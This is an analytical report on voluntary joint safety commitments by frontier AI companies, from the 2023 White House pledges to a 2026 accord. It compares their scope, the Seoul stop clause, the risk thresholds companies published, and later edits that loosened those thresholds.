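# Joint safety commitments by frontier AI companies: what they promised about limiting capabilities and whether they were kept

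## The agreements: who signed, what they promised and which models they cover

A joint safety commitment is a set of promises that several AI companies publicly make about how they build, test and release their models. Governments sponsor most of these agreements, but the promises are voluntary. The leading American companies made their first joint commitment in July 2023. Six companies signed the latest, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), on 29 September 2026. The agreements mainly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, but the exact threshold differs between agreements.

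The signatories are rivals, and a company that holds back a model while its competitors release theirs can lose customers, staff and investors. Each therefore gains by moving first, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Connor Martin applied this reasoning to the Accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He expects the pledge to slow nobody as long as the gains from racing exceed the losses from safety failures. Leading companies may also have a commercial reason to welcome some kinds of restraint. When Microsoft's president backed a licensing regime for highly capable models in July 2023, Carrier Management (2023) reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared it would benefit wealthy first movers, since other companies would struggle with the compliance costs.

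Whether a joint promise restrains the companies that sign it depends a good deal on its wording, specifically on what it forbids, which models it covers and who decides whether its conditions are met.

| Date | Agreement | Sponsor | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US government | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight promises on testing, security, disclosure and research |
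| September 2023 | White House voluntary commitments, second round | US government | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | The same eight promises with a different scope clause |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | UK and South Korea | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai; four more later | Publish a safety framework; do not build or release a model whose risks stay above the company's own threshold |
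| July 2024 | White House voluntary commitments, late signature | US government | Apple | The eight promises of 2023 |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments (China) | AI Industry Alliance of China | Seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba among them | Safety teams, red-teaming, data security, transparency |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Indian government | Global frontier companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam | Publish data on how people use AI; improve testing across languages |
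| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US government | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight |

Seven companies signed the first round of White House commitments in July 2023, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Eight more signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). All seven from July were among the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments, as were Cohere and IBM from the September group. The official page for the Seoul text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was updated on 7 February 2025 to add further organisations. Longterm Wiki puts the total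 at twenty and includes Nvidia, which was not an original signatory.

The signatories changed from one agreement to the next, which matters for any claim about what "the industry" promised. xAI, Elon Musk's company, joined neither White House round in 2023 but signed both the Seoul text and the Accord. Amazon and Microsoft signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul text in 2024 but not the Accord. Five of the six companies that signed the Accord had signed at Seoul, and the sixth, Nvidia, joined the Seoul text later. All six had therefore already accepted the Seoul text, which on paper goes further than the 2026 Accord.

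### The eight White House commitments

The original document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments. The companies intend them to remain in effect until regulation covers substantially the same issues.

1. Red-teaming. Companies test their models by deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities, and they bring in independent experts as well as their own staff. The tests give significant attention to help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, to hacking, to what a model can do with tools (control of physical systems included), to whether it can copy itself, and to bias. The duty attaches to major public releases.
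2. Information sharing. Companies set up or join a forum that develops shared safety standards. Through it they can also exchange information about new capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model, such as refusal training, monitoring or restricted access. The heading commits them only to "work toward" such sharing.
3. Protection of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Companies treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who need it, store the weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats.
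4. Outside reports of flaws. Companies offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find unsafe behaviour and disclose it responsibly, or they add AI systems to the bug-bounty programmes they already run.
5. Marking of AI-generated content. Companies develop watermarks or provenance data for audio and visual content, with tools that let people check whether a company's system made a particular item. Text is not covered, and neither is content that anyone can readily tell from the real thing.
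6. Public reporting. With each significant new release, companies publish a report on safety evaluations, limits of performance, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Such a report is now usually called a system card or model card. Companies may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that they cannot responsibly disclose.
7. Research on societal risks, among them bias, discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to children.
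8. AI for public benefit. Companies support work on problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats, and they back education and training for students and workers.

These promises differ greatly in how easily an outsider could check them. Anyone can look up whether a company published a report with its latest release, but an outsider cannot readily tell whether an insider-threat programme is "robust". The promise to empower trust and safety teams has no stated minimum. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the companies an average score of 52 per cent. Their recommendations address underspecified commitments, among other matters.

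### The scope clause and what it left out

A sentence before the list narrows most of the commitments by limiting any promise about particular models to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples given of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. OpenAI, one of the signatories, published the same clause on its own website in *Moving AI governance forward*.

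The five commitments on red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports depend on this clause because they refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The other three, on information sharing, research and public benefit, name no particular models and so apply whatever a company is building.

The document excluded every model then on the market. As CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out, it also excluded new systems no more capable than GPT-4, and probably narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth. The last exclusion was a problem for a document concerned with biological and cyber risks. It covered only models that were "overall" more powerful, so a specialised model could be unusually good at designing pathogens but out of scope because it was weak at everything else. The document didn't specify a benchmark for the comparison or who should make it.

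*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) describes the focus on frontier models as notable, given the White House's earlier announcements on AI. The focus is defensible because models already in wide use had shown roughly what they could do, while the next ones might have new abilities. It also spares smaller developers the cost of full testing.

The ambiguity of the word "current" is a bigger problem than the narrow scope. If it refers to July 2023, the listed examples set the threshold, and nearly every large general-purpose model released by 2026 exceeds it. If the frontier moves with each release, a model is covered only if it beats everything the company's competitors have already released, so a company that always comes second could keep releasing models without triggering any of the five model-specific promises. The examples slightly favour the fixed reading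 because they are named products, but the document doesn't settle the question.

The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), written for the second round, changed the model-specific promises to cover models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company" that signs. Under the July wording, a company well behind GPT-4 could have signed without having any model to which the promises applied. The September wording covers that company's next flagship even if a rival already sells something better. It still doesn't cover a smaller model released alongside the flagship.

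The September text is softer in other places. Companies promise to give attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification missing from the July version. Red-teaming and information sharing now have to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. A new sentence in the preamble states that companies at different points in AI development have different responsibilities. By the autumn of 2023, fifteen companies had accepted eight commitments with identical headings, but the duties differed slightly between the two groups.

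Both versions also leave a gap for models that a company uses only internally, because the testing and reporting duties begin with a public release. The main protection for these models is the promise to secure unreleased weights, which guards against theft and leaks but does not limit what the company itself does with the model. The company can also still publish the weights on purpose, since the promise's stated aim is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

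### The Seoul text

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul, ten months after the first White House round. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced the list, which for the first time included a Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates alongside the American companies.

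The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories first affirm a set of existing best practices, which are the eight White House commitments in condensed form, including the promise to build AI for the world's greatest challenges. Each company then makes a new promise to publish a safety framework that sets its thresholds for severe risk and explains what it will do when a model reaches them. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes, describe what the companies must do and explain.

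Outcome 1 concerns the management of risk and takes up five of the eight paragraphs.

- Companies assess the risks of a model across its life, always before they deploy it and "as appropriate" before and during training (paragraph I).
- They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, with reasons for where the thresholds lie and examples of situations that would cross them (II).
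- They explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, another word for safeguards, to keep risk within those thresholds (III).
- They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below it (IV). This promise is the stop clause.
- They keep investing in their ability to do all of this (V).

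Outcome 2 covers accountability. In its only paragraph (VI), companies promise to follow the first five paragraphs, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide enough resources.

Under Outcome 3, on transparency, companies promised to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also promised to share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments (VII). Paragraph VIII has them explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

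The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed ...". This definition covers a new model that only equals the best one on the market, which the July 2023 clause did not. Read literally, it excludes a model that is slightly less capable. Like the 2023 clause, it also excludes a narrow biological model, which doesn't perform a wide enough variety of tasks. The commitments can still apply to a model that is never released, because paragraph I covers training and paragraph IV covers development as well as deployment.

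Each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Companies may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. Many people in the field use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability, such as giving real help towards a biological weapon, at which a company says stronger safeguards are due. But two signatories could set very different thresholds and both comply. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, raised this issue on the day of the announcement, saying that thresholds need to be interoperable.

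Others quoted in the UK government's release interpreted the commitments in different ways. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was excited to see so many parties agree to set out "red lines". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments to halt models that present extreme risks, and added that regulation would have to accompany them. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was particularly glad of the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. The text supports all three interpretations, since it includes both a clause on halting models and a sentence saying that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" so long as they publish the change and their reasons.

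### The agreements after Seoul

The AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body, issued the Chinese commitments in December 2024. They cover similar ground to the 2023 list: safety teams, red-teaming, security of data and infrastructure, transparency and safety research. They matter mostly because the signatories include DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the strongest Chinese developers, which had not been among the sixteen companies at Seoul.

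The commitments from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 covered different subjects from earlier ones. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described two, which the Indian government announced and leading frontier companies endorsed. Under the first, companies analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated results. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* says the purpose is to provide evidence for policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic transformation. The second concerns multilingual and contextual evaluation, meaning tests of how well AI works across languages and local settings. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* names Sarvam among the Indian companies that took part.

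Neither promise addresses the severe risks that concerned the Seoul signatories, although Fortune classed both as safety commitments. TIME noted that the commitments did not explicitly mention the efforts at earlier summits to coordinate government action on AI risks. The diplomatic setting may partly explain this. At the same summit, White House official Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

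Seven months later, the Accord returned to the subject of safety. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes it at length and gives the title of the signed document as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and commits the six companies to four layers of controls and audits. The passages in The Tribune apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, but they don't define a frontier model, which the earlier drafters had tried to do.

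### What the promises restrain

A promise in these agreements can limit what a company trains, what it releases, or how fast it increases its models' capabilities. Or it can set none of these limits and cover only how the company tests, protects and reports on whatever it chooses to build. The table sorts the agreements on that basis.

| What is restrained | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | China, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 | Accord, 2026 |
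|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may be trained | No limit | Conditional limit (stop clause) | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| What may be released | No limit | Conditional limit (stop clause) | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| How fast capability may grow | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| How the company tests, protects and reports | Commitments 1 to 7 | Paragraphs I to VIII, apart from the stop clause | All promises | Both promises | All four layers |

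The 2023 list contains no capability limit. A company that follows it tests whether a model can copy itself or help somebody design a weapon, and then publishes what it can of the results. The company does not have to do anything more, whatever the tests find. Commitment 6 comes closest to a limit, because it asks companies to report on tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", but each company decides what counts as fit.

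The White House announcement sounded stronger than the commitments it listed. Its introduction gave companies a duty to establish that a product is safe before the public can use it, but the list that follows reduces this duty to testing and reporting. News coverage followed the introduction. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023), an Associated Press report, described commitments meant to ensure that products are safe before release, while noting the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

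In Commitment 8, the companies promise to support the development and deployment of frontier systems, although the text it appears in is about the dangers of those systems. The commitment places no restraint on the companies, and the Seoul signatories reaffirmed it.

The Seoul commitments set a conditional limit and do not forbid any particular ability, however dangerous. A company may build a model that could help a novice make a weapon if its safeguards bring the remaining risk below the threshold it has set, and paragraph IV leaves that judgement to the company. Unlike the 2023 promises, though, the clause can stop a company from making a model as well as from selling it, because it includes the word "develop".

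None of the agreements limits how fast companies may develop capabilities. The stop clause lets a company with adequate safeguards advance as quickly as it can. Pacing is the idea that companies should slow the growth of capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Much of the argument for it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build more capable successors, which in turn build the next ones. The Tribune reported that the White House meeting of September 2026 followed suggestions from technology executives to slow frontier development or risk losing control. The four layers of the Accord, as the Tribune quoted them, include no provision on pace.

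Promises about conduct can be demanding. An outside test may be a brief exercise shortly before launch, or it may be done by an embedded evaluator, who has continuing, employee-like access inside the company. The results may lead a company to delay or drop a model, but that remains the company's choice. A rival that learns of the same danger can release its model anyway without breaking a promise of this kind.

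### Joint promises, unilateral promises and calls for action

A unilateral commitment is a promise that one company makes about itself. Others may copy it without any agreement between them. The 2023 White House text noted that individual companies may go beyond its list, and Microsoft did so on the day of the announcement. According to Carrier Management, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote of commitments that went further than the White House pledge, including one to support a licensing regime for highly capable models. That is an odd commitment, because it obliges Microsoft to argue for a rule but not to act as though the rule existed.

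The Seoul text combines joint and unilateral promises. Twenty companies jointly promised to set thresholds and to stop if they cannot keep risk below them, but each company sets its thresholds in its own document, which it can rewrite alone. OpenAI had adopted one such document, its Preparedness Framework, the year before the summit. A company that raises a threshold changes its unilateral promise, and the joint promise then applies to the new threshold. The change could still breach the Seoul text if the company did not publish it with reasons, or if the new threshold no longer marks an intolerable risk.

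An executive who urges the whole industry to slow down has made neither kind of promise. Such a call may lead to a commitment, but it doesn't commit the executive's company to anything until the company says what it will do itself. Signed texts can also contain such calls. The Accord's signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which leaves each of them free to oppose any particular bill. In the same passage, they say they are committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them.

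The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that the Trump administration finalised a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models" in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. The think tank describes the covered models in nearly the same words as the Seoul definition. The framework does not qualify as a joint commitment, because that requires a text that companies have publicly accepted. As long as it stays secret, outsiders cannot tell what a participating company has agreed to do.

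## The promise not to build or release models above a risk threshold

The stop clause is the last step of a procedure, so whether it ever applies depends on what a company decides at the earlier steps. The procedure is set out in paragraphs I to IV of AGORA's copy of the Seoul text.

| Step | Key words | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify severe risks | Assess risks "across the AI lifecycle" | The company, which should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
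| 2. Set the limit | The level at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" | The company, with input from "trusted actors" |
| 3. Test the model | Assess whether thresholds "have been breached" | The company |
| 4. Apply safeguards | "keep risks within defined thresholds" | The company |
| 5. Judge the remaining risk | Go on "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds" | The company |
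| 6. Stop | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | The company |

Outsiders can advise the company but have no veto at any step. Its thresholds should still align with any relevant international agreements that its home government has joined.

If a company has a suitable safeguard but hasn't finished installing it, it has to hold the model until it judges the remaining risk to be below its limit. The full stop applies only if no safeguard would reduce the risk enough. The text has no rule on how long a halt should last or who may end it. It also has no specific requirement to announce a halt, although the general promise of public transparency in paragraph VII would probably cover one, subject to its exceptions.

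The promise not to develop a dangerous model is harder to apply than the promise not to release one, because a company can't test a model before training it. It has to forecast what the model will be able to do, or test it at intervals during training. The Seoul text requires such early assessments only "as appropriate", but it also asks companies to monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how some companies have turned this into rules of their own. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or is forecast to reach, the company's highest threshold. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets "alert thresholds" slightly before its main ones, to flag a model that might cross a main threshold before the next assessment.

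Who makes the decision within a company can also vary. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. The institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two companies build the same model, which has a 1 in 500 chance per year of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and a 1 in 5,000 chance with them.

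- Company A has set its limit at 1 in 1,000. The remaining risk is a fifth of that, so A may release the model.
- Company B has set its limit at 1 in 10,000. The remaining risk is twice that, so B may not release the model. It has to halve the risk again, and if it can't, it has to stop.

Both companies have kept the same joint promise. The model still reaches the public because A releases it, and B loses the business. B could also raise its limit to 1 in 1,000, publish its reasons and release the model unchanged.

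The clause also applies to each company separately and doesn't limit the total risk. If ten companies each released a model with a remaining risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 1 in 500. That is as high as the risk from the original model without safeguards and twice what A considers tolerable, yet all ten companies could be within their own limits.

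### Why frameworks use capability thresholds

The example works because it supplies the probabilities. A real company would have to estimate them without a record of past AI catastrophes to draw on. The chance that a model helps somebody kill thousands of people depends on how many people want to do so, how skilled they are, whether they can get the materials, and how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. If the estimate of 1 in 5,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true risk is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000, and neither A nor B knows whether it is over its limit.

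The figures companies give usually describe the size of the harm, not its likelihood. In the frameworks the Future of Life Institute compared, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion, in a separate document for legal compliance. Google DeepMind gives no figure. The wording on likelihood is much looser. xAI refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which could mean 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

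Most frameworks therefore replace the probability with a capability threshold. The company starts with a threat model, which is a plausible path to a catastrophe, such as a novice making a known pathogen. It works out what an AI model would have to be able to do to make that path easier. It then tests for those abilities and applies stronger safeguards to any model that has them. The company can run these tests before release without knowing how many would-be attackers there are.

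This method makes the last two steps of the stop clause less definite. Refusal training and monitoring mostly make a model's abilities harder to use without removing them, so a model that has crossed a capability threshold usually stays above it. The company then needs another standard for deciding when the safeguards are good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's standard, which is not to deploy a model at its "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Company A could compare 1 in 5,000 with 1 in 1,000, but OpenAI's standard doesn't specify a number.

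### Who published a framework, and when

The Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, put the deadline at 10 February 2025. Anthropic issued its first version in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and OpenAI adopted its own framework the same year. Nvidia, Magic (an American start-up), MiniMax and 01.AI joined the agreement only on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, as MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported.

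An early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that soon afterwards ten companies had published finished frameworks and xAI had published a draft. That version must date from no earlier than 7 February 2025, because it counts the late signatories, and no later than mid-April, when OpenAI replaced the version of its framework listed there. The table combines this list with METR's later ones.

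| Status | Based in the United States | Based elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework by mid-April 2025 at the latest | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Cohere (Canada), G42 (United Arab Emirates), Naver (South Korea) |
| Draft by then, finished version by August 2025 | xAI | None |
| Published after METR's early list, by December 2025 | Nvidia | None |
| Related document that METR does not count | IBM | Samsung (South Korea) |
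| No framework | Inflection | 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (China), Mistral (France), Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) |

xAI was clearly late. In May 2025 Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that the company had also missed a deadline it had set itself for the final version. The finished document is dated 20 August, six months after the joint deadline.

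METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, all from signatories. Ten came from the original sixteen companies, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. The remaining eight of the twenty signatories have no framework that METR counts. They include IBM, whose document METR describes as a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose document covers on-device AI. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere, where none of the three Chinese companies had.

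This appears to be the latest full count. The Future of Life Institute has since checked nine leading companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. These included two of the eight signatories counted as lacking a framework, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Neither had published one by then, sixteen months after the deadline.

In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the institute's report penalises open-source efforts. Mistral publishes its model weights, so its customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to build in. That may be a fair complaint about the institute's grades, but it doesn't explain Mistral's missing framework. The Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and Meta published a framework even though its global affairs president, Nick Clegg, promoted the open-source Llama 3 in the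 UK government's announcement of the commitments. In the same announcement, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit, but Inflection is still on METR's list of companies without one.

Publishing a document satisfies only part of the promise. The Midas Project reported on 19 February 2025 that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component. Judging by METR's early list, only seven of the sixteen lacked a finished framework. The counts may differ partly because of timing, but the Midas Project also applied a stricter standard, counting Meta among the ten even though it had published a framework.

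### What the published frameworks contain

METR also checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements. The last column of the table is worked out from METR's lists of the companies whose frameworks include each element.

| Element | Number of frameworks | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
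| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Oversight of how the company follows the policy | 12 | None |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |

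All twelve companies explained how they would update their frameworks, but only eight said when they would halt development. Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Amazon, Naver and xAI set them only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia set them only for development, and Cohere set neither. So at the end of 2025, six of the twenty signatories had published conditions for both parts of the stop clause. The other fourteen had also accepted the joint promise, but they hadn't fully set out the "explicit processes" that paragraph IV requires.

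METR's table records whether a framework includes an element, so a weak halting condition counts the same as a strict one. Three of the six complete frameworks have also changed since then, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in 2026.

The missing tests of full ability matter too, because testers who don't try hard enough to get a dangerous answer out of a model may place it below a threshold it has crossed. The company would then release the model without considering whether to stop.

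Cohere's framework is so different partly because it covers other risks, namely malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code or text that leads to illegal discrimination. Cohere signalled these priorities in the Seoul announcement, where its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. These are real harms, but it's doubtful that a document about them is the framework "focused on severe risks" that the signatories promised.

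### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Companies have set very different thresholds for the same danger. The table shows how OpenAI, Amazon and xAI approach biological weapons, using passages that METR quoted in December 2025. OpenAI's and xAI's thresholds also cover chemical weapons, and Amazon's covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | OpenAI ("High") | Amazon ("Critical") | xAI |
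|---|---|---|---|
| The line | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | Other publicly available research and tools | Nothing |
| What the company measures | What the model can do | What the model can do | How often the model answers |

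Another hypothetical model helps novices more than any tool from 2021 did, but no more than an open-weight model already available for download. Under OpenAI's framework, it has reached the High threshold, so OpenAI cannot deploy it until the safeguards are good enough. Under Amazon's framework, it has not reached the threshold, because it adds nothing to what is publicly available. It answers 3 in 100 restricted questions, which meets xAI's criterion for deployment. The same test results could therefore delay its release at one signatory and allow it at two others.

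The choice of baseline has a large effect over time. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, while Amazon's rises as public tools improve. A moving baseline makes some sense, because withholding help that people can easily get elsewhere prevents little harm. But if every company used one, each release could raise the baseline for the next, and abilities that would have crossed the threshold a year earlier might no longer do so. A single careless release could have this effect, even if it came from a non-signatory.

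xAI's criterion has the advantage of being a number, which the company worked out with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, using a set of harmless and restricted questions. It is an average, however, and doesn't show whether the few questions that the model does answer are the important ones. It also measures the model's behaviour with safeguards in place, so a model could become far more knowledgeable about pathogens without getting any closer to the limit. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's figures aren't tied to any specific threat scenario, and that no procedure connects a breach to a decision about deployment.

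Governments had hoped to narrow such differences. On the last day of the Seoul summit, 27 nations and the EU said they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China was not among them, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Ten months after Paris, the companies were still using the three thresholds above.

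### Whether companies should set their own thresholds

The main argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that nobody yet knows where the right ones are, so a joint threshold agreed in 2024 would have committed twenty companies to a guess. In its framework, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of risk assessment is still "nascent and evolving". In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that might need stronger safeguards but declined to set a threshold, saying that the right level wasn't clear. It added that stronger safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary, for instance because the same abilities are useful for defence.

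The industry may also learn from companies setting different thresholds. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, welcomed the flexibility of the Seoul text when the UK government announced it. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected it to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. But this can work only if companies write their thresholds clearly enough for others to compare them.

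*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve published frameworks, found their commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. For example, a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios. To tell whether a model had reached the threshold, someone with all the test results would still need to know which scenarios the company used and how much expected harm it counts as severe.

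The Seoul text requires thresholds that somebody can check, but it doesn't specify who, so a company could argue that an assessment by its own staff is enough.

Critics can therefore say that each signatory defines its own compliance. A company may set its limit so high that no model will ever reach it, though outsiders can see this and object if the limit is clear. If the limit is vague, the company can decide what it means after seeing the test results, when it has already paid for the training and a rival may be about to launch.

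The immaturity of the science is a good reason for thresholds to be qualitative and open to revision, but a weaker excuse for frameworks that fall short of what other companies already do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculates that a company could score three times the current median by adopting every leading practice its peers already use. Some of what is missing doesn't depend on measurement. For example, even without better tests for biological weapons, Amazon could write down who would decide to halt a training run and what would have to change before it could resume.

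## How companies changed their thresholds and conditions after signing

Each signatory sets its own thresholds, so it can change what the stop clause requires of it by editing its framework and publishing its reasons. The table compares the main edits with the clause. The wording comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and from versions 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026) and 3.4 (July 2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. An edit contradicts the stop clause if a company could follow its new framework and still break the clause. An edit narrows the clause if the company would have to stop in fewer situations.

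| Edit | Earlier position | Later position | Effect on the stop clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided triggers stronger safeguards | The same ability leads to more testing and faster preparation | Formally intact, with one trigger fewer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is one of the tracked risks | Persuasion is outside the framework | Narrowed |
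| OpenAI, April 2025 | No condition on rivals | If a rival lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Narrowed |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "we will pause training until we have implemented" the required security | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (on safety measures recommended for the whole industry) | Contradicted in some situations |
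| Anthropic, July 2026 | Research threshold: a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Research threshold: models could replace the research staff, or AI has probably doubled the pace of progress | Formally intact, with the threshold moved |

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025, eleven months after the Seoul summit. The new clause applies if another company develops or releases a model at one of OpenAI's two thresholds, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area of risk, on four conditions:

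- it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did;
- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Under the second condition, OpenAI would have to measure how much risk its model adds to a world that already contains the rival's model, whereas the stop clause concerns the risk that remains in a company's own model.

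Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival's model without safeguards has a 1 in 500 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI's model with light safeguards would have a 1 in 1,000 chance if it were the only one available. But most people who would misuse OpenAI's model can already use the rival's, so releasing it might raise the total risk only from 1 in 500 to 1 in 490. OpenAI could call that increase negligible and release a model that it would have held back the month before.

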